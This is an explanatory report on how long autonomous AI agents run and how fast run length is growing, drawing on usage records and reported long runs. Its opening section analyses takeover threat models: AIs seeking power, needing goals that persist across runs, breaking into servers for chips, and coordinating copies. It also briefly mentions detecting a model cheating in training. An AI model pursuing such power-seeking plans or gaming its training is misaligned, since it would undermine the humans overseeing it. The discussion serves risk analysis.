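# How Long Autonomous AI Agents Actually Run, and How Fast Run Length Is Growing

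## What counts as one run, and the different ways of timing it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue an assigned goal. If a programmer asks one to repair a failing test, for example, the agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the test again, and continues until the test passes or it gives up. A run is an agent's work on one assignment from start to final stop, without human direction in between, and it can last from seconds to days. Run length affects how much people can delegate and how often they have to check the work. It also matters to some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they require an AI to keep the same goal throughout a long plan.

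### Why run length matters to the catastrophe argument

In those arguments, an AI seizes power because power would help it reach some further goal. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* includes an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions for this, meaning that the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. The necessary horizon depends on how fast the AI could take power and use it, though many takeover plans probably require a fair amount of patience.

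That condition concerns how far into the future a goal reaches, not how long the agent with the goal keeps running. An agent that runs for ten minutes could in principle have a goal that reaches into the next century, but it would have only ten minutes to act on it, and whatever ran afterwards would have to do the rest. Completing the plan therefore requires something that preserves the goal from the first step to the last.

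*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, contrasts a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context with a system that can pursue goals capably but whose goal, if it has one, depends on the context. If the goal is fixed, every copy of the AI shares it, so one run can hand its plan to the next. If the goal depends on context, a new run starts with new instructions and perhaps a new goal. We can then expect the goal to persist only within a single run, and the whole plan must fit inside that run, so an agent that stops after six hours could not carry out a plan that needs six months.

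The participants in the dialogue disagree about what an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning research project would be like. One thinks it could be a set of learned habits that work well for research projects, and might never be inclined to break into a server to get more computing chips. The other answers that any really novel six-month project contains at least ten parts further from the AI's training data than the break-in would be, so an AI that generalises to those parts would probably generalise to the break-in too. The sceptic had no refutation but stayed unsure. The disagreement matters because run length would be nearly irrelevant to the argument if capable AIs acquire goals that stay the same across contexts.

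The argument may also not need a context-bound goal that lasts as long as the plan, because money, computing power and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal. Successive runs with different goals might all seek them, and each might build on what earlier runs had gained. But copies of one model need not act as a team. *AI identity is not tied to its model*, a forum post prompted by the behaviour of agents on the social network Moltbook, argues that agents do not particularly identify with the model they share, which makes the coordination for a sudden takeover less likely. Nor does a long run guarantee that a goal will last, since it may drift while the agent works. Run length therefore tests only one premise of one version of the argument, that a context-bound goal could last as long as the plan.

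### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software that supplies tools, feeds results back and controls when the model continues or stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message for the user.

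A run that lasts ten hours is therefore made up of many separate calls to the model. Codex sends the conversation so far with each call, and the model gets most of its information about earlier steps from that growing text. The time between calls is spent running tests, downloading files or waiting for another system to reply.

The text cannot grow without limit because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, input and output combined. Before the window fills up, a harness can apply compaction, which replaces the working context with a summary so that the agent can continue.

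The harness controls the loop, so the same model may run for very different lengths of time in different products, and even "finished" has more than one meaning. GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of its Copilot coding agent documentation, distinguishes a signal that the loop has ended from the model's signal that the task is complete. In ordinary chat, the agent may stop without ever giving the completion signal. In autopilot mode, the harness responds to such a stop by automatically sending a message telling the model to keep working, which restarts the loop. Timing only the first pass would therefore give a shorter run than timing until the completion signal.

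### Turns, sessions, runs and instances

A turn is the agent's work from one human input until it stops, asks a question or is interrupted. A session is a series of turns in one continuing conversation. Suppose a programmer sends an agent twelve messages during an afternoon and closes the window the next morning. The session lasted perhaps eighteen hours and had twelve turns, the longest of which may have taken six minutes. If the programmer had set one large job and gone home, the whole run could have been a single turn.

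Published sources use these words in conflicting ways, sometimes within one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, times a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit instead defines a turn as one pass through the loop. The documentation's example, a request to fix some failing tests, takes four turns by that definition but would be one turn in the usage study. GitHub likewise counts each call to the model as a turn, while Bolin counts everything from the user's input to the agent's reply. A developer capping spending needs to count model calls, but the longer unit is necessary for measuring how long people leave agents alone.

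"Session" is an even looser term. OpenAI's engineers store each Codex session in a "thread", which users can resume later or fork into two (Chen, 2026, *Unlocking the Codex harness*). Such a session has no natural end, and its age reveals little about how long the agent worked. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "episode" for one complete attempt at a task and ties "session" to the user's interface. One session may contain many episodes or none, and one episode may span several sessions. An episode is close to a run, except that the definition does not rule out human help along the way.

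The survey also distinguishes three terms that are often mistaken for measures of duration. "Long-horizon" describes a task that needs many steps, "long-context" describes a model that can take in a lot of text at once, and "long-term memory" describes a system that keeps information from one step or session to the next. A task with a thousand quick steps, for example, may well finish sooner than a ten-step task that includes a slow simulation.

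Some of the confusion comes from missing data. Anthropic can time whole stretches of work in Claude Code, but not in most agents that other firms build, because it has no reliable way to link the separate requests those agents send to its models. Some comes from loose wording. The summary of Anthropic's study refers to the "longest-running sessions", although the study measured turns, and The Decoder, a technology news site, called the same durations "work steps" in its text and "work sessions" in a caption.

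Some cases are hard to classify even with fixed definitions. A Codex turn pauses when the agent needs permission for a command, as Chen describes, and resumes when the user clicks "allow" or "deny". The click gives the agent little direction, but the length of the turn now depends on how quickly the user responds. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research campaign made up of hundreds of sessions, in which a clock kept waking the agent and a person checked in once a day to answer its questions. The campaign had one goal, but on a strict reading it was several runs, because a human gave direction between them. Anyone who calls it one run should mention the daily check-ins.

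An instance is one running copy of a model with its own working context. Many instances can do unrelated jobs while sharing the same weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Philosophers have studied what to count because they want to know what, if anything, in these systems might have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main candidates and favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. Hardware is a poor candidate because successive steps of a single conversation may take place in different data centres and one chip can serve many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the thing we talk to more closely to the conversation's thread of memory, and he thinks it can survive a change of model halfway through.

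An instance in the timing sense is close to Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance. One run may involve several instances, one after another or side by side, as when a harness switches models or starts a helper on part of the job. Timing can show that the assignment continued through such a change, but the catastrophe argument depends on whether the goal also continued, which timing cannot show.

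### Four quantities that all come in hours

Suppose three agents work in parallel for 10 hours, each sitting idle for 2 of them, on a job that would take a skilled person 80 hours. Four different figures describe the length of this job.

| Quantity | How to count it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Time on an outside clock, including waiting and idling | 10 hours |
| Active working time | Wall-clock time minus waiting and idling, for each agent | 10 − 2 = 8 hours |
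| Cumulative agent-hours | The running times of all agents added together | 3 × 10 = 30 hours, of which 3 × 8 = 24 active |
| Human-equivalent task length | Time a skilled person would need for the job | 80 hours |

Wall-clock time is the easiest to measure well. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a set of experiments on how agents manage time, uses a timer outside the agent's sealed environment, where the agent can't alter it. The timer starts when the agent receives the task and stops when the agent's session ends. Such a timer can't separate work from waiting, so if an agent issues a command to sleep for an hour, that hour counts as part of the run.

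Active working time corrects for this, but researchers have to choose which pauses to subtract. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of whether agents can build climate models, allows each run six hours of "eligible time". The clock stops if the model provider reports a used-up quota and gives a reset time, and it stops for up to ten minutes during a brief service failure. It keeps running if the provider sends a rate-limit error with no reset time. A six-hour run can therefore take much longer in elapsed time, which the test limits separately to 18 hours. Nijkamp and colleagues similarly list calendar days separately from days "under the clock". There is no common rule for the time an agent spends waiting for its own program to finish, so one author may count it as work and another as idling.

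Cumulative agent-hours grow with the number of agents. If a hundred agents each run for 10 hours, they accumulate 1,000 agent-hours. That total may be a fair guide to cost or the volume of work, but no single agent has run for longer than 10 hours.

Human-equivalent task length is a property of the job, so the 80 hours in the example would stay at 80 whether the agents finished in one hour or took a month. The best-known figures of this kind come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its "time horizon" is the human-equivalent task length at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at that success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says explicitly that it is not the time an agent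 can work alone, although people often read it that way.

The wall-clock length of a single run is the most relevant measure for the catastrophe argument, because a plan that involves other people, shipments or construction happens in real time. Active time matters too, since an idle agent does nothing for its goal. In the example, each agent could have held a goal for 10 hours and acted on it for 8. Treating the 80 hours as run length would overstate it eightfold. Human-equivalent length is still useful for estimating how much work an agent might fit into the time it has.

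Evidence about these quantities comes from several kinds of sources. Companies' usage records cover very large numbers of turns, usually in one product. Reports of single long runs show the extremes, though people tend to publish the runs that went well. Timed experiments measure time reliably but use artificial tasks. Descriptions of harnesses explain what makes a run end. Benchmarks such as METR's measure tasks by how long they take humans, so converting those lengths to run times requires a separate measurement of the agent's speed.

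## Usage records: how long coding agents work before they stop

The largest published record of how long agents work comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, through which other firms' software calls its models. Only the Claude Code data include durations. They come from interactive sessions, in which a person can answer, approve or interrupt, and nearly all of the work is programming. The durations are elapsed time, so waiting for a slow test suite counts as part of the turn. For the API, the study examined about a million individual tool calls, such as running a command.

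### The median turn and the longest one in a thousand

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A user who sent fifty messages every working day would, on average, see a turn that long about once a month.

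After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons, though it expects there were others. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in a more varied mix of work. People also returned from holidays and may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6, but Anthropic describes only the decline in its text.

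A percentile of turn length can fall while ambitious use grows. Suppose an agent's users start 10,000 turns in a day, and exactly ten last longer than 45 minutes. Those ten are the longest 0.1% of turns, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. A month later, new users with small requests have doubled the total to 20,000 turns, while the existing users, now more ambitious, start fifteen turns of more than 45 minutes. The longest 0.1% is now twenty turns, so the percentile is about the length of the twentieth-longest turn. If that turn lasts 38 minutes, the percentile has fallen by seven minutes, even though the number of turns over 45 minutes has grown by half.

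The same arithmetic can also raise the figure. If people who make small work requests go on holiday while hobbyists keep using the agents, the percentile rises even though no one is delegating more than before. This could account for part of the early January peak, in which case the rise since September would look steeper than the change in habits.

### Later and independent records

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides data from outside Anthropic that run to September 2026. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half. The 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes over the whole period. The median stayed fairly stable while the longest turns fluctuated, unlike the steady climb that Anthropic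 saw in late 2025.

These developers are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. The sample also misses some failures, because a session's logs never become public if the user discards all of the agent's output. The sample therefore can't show whether turns grew longer across the whole user base during 2026.

Long turns were far more common in a smaller group of users. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. It measures requests, which are close to turns. According to SyFI, the research group that hosts the data, a request is timed from the user's message to the agent's final response, including waits for tools. The median was 38 seconds and the 99th percentile was 43.9 minutes, which is about the 99.9th percentile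 for turns among Claude Code users in general. The developers were using agents for research on computer systems, where building and testing software can take a long time, so the kind of work may explain much of the difference.

The average request in that group took 4.3 minutes, almost seven times the median. The percentiles imply that the longest tenth of requests took up at least a third of the agents' total time, and long requests may well account for most of it.

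Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives the highest figure for extreme run length. It covers Claude Code use among customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Whole sessions had a median length of 1 minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The median is imprecise because Jellyfish's formula adds one minute to every duration. The lowest possible value is therefore 1, which seems to mean only that the session began and ended within the same logged minute.

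| Source | What it timed | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns, late 2025 to early 2026 | about 45 seconds | not stated | not stated | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code turns, January to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | under 1.5 minutes | not stated | 55 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex requests, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes | not stated |
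| Jellyfish Research (vendor) | Claude Code sessions, 2026 | 1 minute | not stated | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

The samples differ too much to treat the rows as a trend. In all of them, though, half of turns end within about a minute, and turns of an hour or more are rare in interactive use.

Jellyfish Research also argues that newer models lengthen the longest turns, but its chart only weakly supports this. The 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it jumped above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90, within the older model's range. The jump may have occurred because early adopters tried the new model on their largest jobs.

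### What fills a long turn

Agents may spend much of a long turn waiting for tools. Zhu and colleagues found that tools took about 60% of the time agents needed to complete requests, and the model spent most of the rest generating text. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. A tool call can involve real work, such as compiling a program or training a model, but the agent often has nothing to do until it ends.

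Some of the longest turns in the Jellyfish data are extreme cases of this. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another ran every ten minutes on a scheduled job and produced no output, and Jellyfish Research compares it to a "bot" rather than an agent. Both would count as long autonomous runs by wall-clock time, though a simple script could have done most of the second agent's work.

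Session age is an even worse guide to how long an agent works. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, and one in a hundred stayed open for more than 206 hours, or over eight days. Waiting for the user's next message took up 92% of all session time. An eight-day session in these logs would in most cases be a window that a developer had left open.

### What makes turns end

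Anthropic had Claude classify why work stopped in 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The percentages below are for the most common reasons in each group.

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
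| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a quarter of Claude's own stops were requests for access or approval. Users could prevent many of these by granting permissions in advance, so these stops are weak evidence of how long the model could have kept working. In 17% of interruptions, however, Claude was slow, stuck or excessive, and more time might only have prolonged the problem.

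Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It warns, however, that Claude may ask at the wrong moments and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

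Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their Claude Code data, where the agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The interruption rate is close to Anthropic's for new users, so the two studies differ mainly in how often the agent asks questions. Part of that difference may come from the counting method, because Baumann and colleagues count uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent wrote at the end of its reply. The two groups of users also differ. It is unclear whether agents or people do more to keep turns short until someone applies one definition to both sets of data.

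People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. People who stop checking every command beforehand have more reason to interrupt, because they have to stop the agent when it goes wrong. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default they disliked.

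The length of a turn also depends partly on how well the user knows the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions and counts actions instead of time. A typical session had about four turns, and each message from the user set off around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The number was about five for novices at the task and twelve for experts. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work and the model family.

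Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude itself judged both difficulty and success. Fewer interventions per session don't necessarily mean longer turns, because the sessions could also have become shorter.

### Why 71 agent-hours a day is not a 71-hour run

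OpenAI's published figures for Codex are much larger because they measure a different quantity. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) calculated how long each user's agents worked per day. For each turn, they counted the model's response time and any gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, which cover most tool calls. They excluded longer gaps, which often mean the agent has paused or is waiting for its user. They then added up the time for all interactive turns the user started that calendar day, including overlapping ones.

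On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent time. That could be a single 2.5-hour turn or 200 turns of 45 seconds. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently accumulated about 71 hours in an average day, so they each averaged about three agents working at once over the full 24 hours (71 ÷ 24 ≈ 3). Ten agents that each worked for a little over seven hours would produce the same total, as would 142 half-hour turns, so an employee can reach it without any run lasting a day.

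Other figures in the study confirm that OpenAI's staff use many agents at once. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents simultaneously at some point, and only 10.7% never ran more than one. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once, and daily agent time was much lower, although it was growing among the heaviest users.

The daily totals don't show how long the longest single turn lasted. A turn counts in full towards the day it starts, so one that continues overnight makes the first day's total too high. The rule about gaps can make totals too low, because if an agent waits 40 minutes for a program to finish, those 40 minutes aren't counted. Johnston and colleagues report run time as totals per user, not for single turns, so their data have no equivalent of Anthropic's 45-second median or 45-minute extreme.

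People did ask for larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, according to an automated estimate. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Requests for more than an hour of human work were most common at the start of a conversation, where they were over twice as likely as in the fourth turn. This suggests that people often delegate a large job first and then ask for corrections, which would produce one long turn followed by several short ones. But the eight hours refer to how long a person would take, and the agent may have needed only a fraction of that time.

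### Is there a "deployment overhang"?

Anthropic concludes from its study that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, changes in users' habits or companies' default settings could quickly increase run lengths, even without better models.

One argument for the overhang is that the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly between October and January. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause, the figure would have jumped with each release. The smooth rise instead suggests that experienced users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. But better models alone might also produce a smooth rise, because people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and a seven-day average blurs sudden changes. The fluctuations in the Jellyfish data after the release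 of Opus 4.7 would fit such gradual discovery.

Anthropic acknowledges that other factors also affect the figure. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner, and subagents, which work on parts of a job in parallel, also shorten turns. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Harder tasks lengthen turns, and new users change the mix of turns measured. If a faster model cut a turn from 40 minutes to 20, that would lower the percentile without reducing the agent's autonomy. The curve combines all these effects, so it can't show how much autonomy users were withholding.

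The staff figures have a similar weakness. Interventions fell while success rose, but the models also improved between August and December. Employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct. If so, autonomy was keeping pace with capability, and there may have been no gap between them. To demonstrate an overhang, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with less supervision and get equally good results.

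Anthropic also contrasts its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours half the time. The first figure measures how long the agent ran, while the second measures how long a person would need for the same work. Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable, yet still concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The numbers alone do not support that conclusion, because an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would fit both.

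Some evidence points against a large overhang in everyday work. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Only 59% of the code agents wrote remained in the versions developers saved. If people have to correct almost half of all turns, longer turns could often mean more work in the wrong direction. However, the researchers used a language model to label the corrections, and some occurred because users changed their minds rather than because the agent made a mistake.

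OpenAI's employees delegate far more work to agents than its customers do, which is better evidence that an overhang exists. The employees have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, similar patterns should appear wherever the same model is available. Habits, cost and workplace rules therefore seem to hold back the total amount of delegated work, so a modest overhang is likely, but mainly in how many agents people run. Whether it extends to the length of a single run is still uncertain, since a person can add agent-hours by running more agents without letting any one work longer.

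A turn may also be short because the task was small, rather than because someone restricted the agent. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, and an agent that answers such a question in 20 seconds has finished its task.

### What usage records leave out

These studies may have missed the longest runs. A developer who wants an agent to work overnight might start it from a script or a scheduler and let it run without a conversation. Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover only interactive use, and the June study describes the excluded non-interactive use as a "substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues also exclude turns run as part of a batch script. Jellyfish Research did not separate the two kinds of use, so some of its longest sessions may have been background jobs.

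Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's API are almost as hard to observe. Anthropic estimated that 73% of these agents' tool calls had some human involvement. It treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds because the classifier it used sometimes detected a person where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones such as writing a compiler. Less supervision of complex work would be consistent with long runs, but Anthropic can't measure how long these agents run.

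Nearly all the durations come from two programming products. Software accounted for almost half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programming gives an agent frequent feedback, since it can run its code and see whether the tests pass. An agent that handles purchases or correspondence may have to wait days for a reply, so its runs could last much longer with very little activity, but programming records can't be used to estimate how much longer.

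Usage records also cannot establish how long an agent would run if people left it alone. If a user interrupts after twelve minutes, the record shows that the agent could keep going for at least twelve minutes, but not whether it would have stopped at thirteen or continued for a day. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Stops for permission cause the same problem, because a different harness might have let the agent continue. A long turn also does not show that the agent was still making progress at the end.

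Even for the products they cover, these studies provide little information about the longest turns. Out of a million turns, a thousand run longer than the 99.9th percentile, and that percentile would be the same whether the longest lasted two hours or two weeks.

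## Reported cases: the longest runs, from hours to more than a week

Most evidence about very long runs comes from companies describing a single job, often while launching a new model. The longest published duration was seven hours in May 2025, and by January 2026 it was more than three weeks. But these figures measure such different things that comparing them directly would be a mistake. Five questions help to sort them out:

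1. Who reports the run? The user who set the job usually knows best what happened, while a developer has a model to sell.
2. Was it one agent or many? A team can keep a project going for longer than any of its members runs.
3. Did a person step in? Guidance halfway through splits one long run into several shorter ones.
4. Was the time spent working or waiting?
5. Did anyone check the output? An agent can stay busy for days without getting anywhere.

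*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes five months of unattended work on a software developer's own projects. A small computer starts a new Claude Code session five times a day, and Holloran reviews the results. The five-month figure therefore covers roughly 750 separate runs rather than a single long one.

Team size is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show how long any one agent ran. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Some agents also do very little during a run. In the 72-hour business trial described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), one agent slept for over 40 hours straight.

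### Seven hours at Rakuten

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it shared a comment from a manager at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, who said the model had "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours" on a complex project (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's customer story *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* describes a job that Claude Code finished in seven hours. Kenta Naruse, a machine-learning engineer, asked it to add a feature to vLLM, a large open-source library for running language models. The feature extracts activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The new code reproduced the results of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy, which provided an objective check on the output.

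The story calls this "a single run", but Naruse also says, "I just provided occasional guidance." The seven hours were therefore a session with several turns. The story does not specify how often Naruse stepped in, so the longest stretch without guidance could have been six hours or forty minutes. It also does not separate time spent coding from time spent waiting for builds and tests. The summary calls the job "refactoring", which means reorganising code without changing what it does, but the main text describes a new feature.

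Naruse's seven-hour job ended because Claude had finished it. A bigger job might have lasted longer, and a faster model would have finished this one sooner. Fortune (2025) later treated seven hours as the model's limit, writing in September that Opus 4 could operate autonomously for "only seven hours".

Long unattended runs have since become ordinary at Rakuten, according to *Working at the frontier*, a later Anthropic story about the company. Human judgement is now the bottleneck there, because the number of tasks keeps growing and people still have to assess the results.

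### Runs of a day or more

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the September 2025 launch announcement, reports that the model stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks, but does not describe the tasks. Fortune added that the agent built an entire software application with minimal oversight. Another press report, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, said that the agent wrote about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it finished the task.

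Eleven thousand lines is not much code for 30 hours. At about ten tokens per line, it comes to 110,000 tokens, which a model writing 60 tokens a second could produce in half an hour. The agent must have spent nearly all of its time on something other than writing the final code. It may have been reading, reasoning, testing and rewriting, or just waiting. The announcement does not include a breakdown.

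Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, using compaction whenever its context window was nearly full. OpenAI published a video of the model reorganising the code of Codex itself, but trimmed it and sped it up, so viewers can't time the work. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI shared no details of the day-long tasks. OpenAI says the model eventually delivers a successful result, but not how often.

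The best-documented long run by a single agent comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In May 2026, its Qwen team asked its Qwen3.7-Max model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on an AI chip. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the model started with a task description, the existing code and an evaluation script, but no documentation for the chip, which had not appeared in its training.

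Over about 35 hours, the agent made 1,158 tool calls and ran 432 evaluations. It was fairly active, averaging a tool call every 1.8 minutes and an evaluation about every five minutes, including the time it spent waiting for code to compile and run. It redesigned the kernel several times and was still finding meaningful improvements after 30 hours. The final version was on average ten times as fast as the original.

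Alibaba gave four other models the same job under the same conditions. The best of them, GLM 5.1, made the kernel 7.3 times as fast, while the older Qwen3.6-Plus made it only 1.1 times as fast. Some runs ended early because the harness counted five rounds in a row without a tool call as giving up. A higher limit might have produced longer runs from the same models, though perhaps not better kernels.

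Qwen3.7-Max also spent 86 hours monitoring a training process for signs that the model in training was cheating, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*. It checked 13,952 records of attempted tasks and flagged 1,618. The work built on itself to some extent, because Qwen3.7-Max added 13 detection rules along the way. But the length of the job depended on how long the training lasted, and most checks could be done without remembering the earlier ones. The 35-hour run, spent optimising one program, is therefore better evidence of sustained work towards a goal.

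### Projects with many agents

The longest reported runs were by teams of agents. By January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, had used hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one user-interface framework to another. The new code passed automated tests but still needed careful review.

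*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) summarises how Cursor organised the work. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. This way, a project can continue for weeks even if every worker stops after a single task.

The number of agents can also be a misleading measure of how much work was done. In August 2026, Anthropic staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved claim about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Anthropic reported that Claude did not prove the hypothesis but did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from the previous bound of 41.6%.

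Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the effort took a day and a half and used about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. That averages about 240 tokens a second, which four agents could produce at 60 tokens a second each. If the total includes the subagents' output, only a few of the 60 can have been writing at once, on average.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians then wanted to formalise it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to do this. The project has funding from 2024 to 2029 and was not expected to produce a full formal proof even by then.

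Claude's first attempts at the task failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from the research group of Tianyi Peng, who works at both Anthropic and Columbia University.

DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each statement has its own "card", with the theorem at the top. An agent can prove a card by assuming simpler statements, which become cards further down the tree. Other agents usually check that a new statement is true as written before anyone works on it. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify mathematics. The platform marks a card as proved once Lean has accepted its proof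 and every card below it is proved.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the successful run, which started in the early hours of August 7, 2026, with dozens of agents working in parallel. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

The agents often overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the remaining work on a major theorem by Barry Mazur. That afternoon they cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished the same evening. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step estimated to take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written on Friday, two days earlier, already contained most of the hard part. The agent's context, its notes or the platform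 had preserved that earlier work over the two days.

The agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on August 17, roughly 260 hours after the start. Within seconds, the platform marked the remaining cards above it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

People wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one line stating the theorem. But they occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, for example by asking them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. By the strict definition, the eleven days therefore contain more than one run, as Naruse's seven hours did. The case is still strong evidence of sustained autonomous work by a team of agents, because the interventions were so slight.

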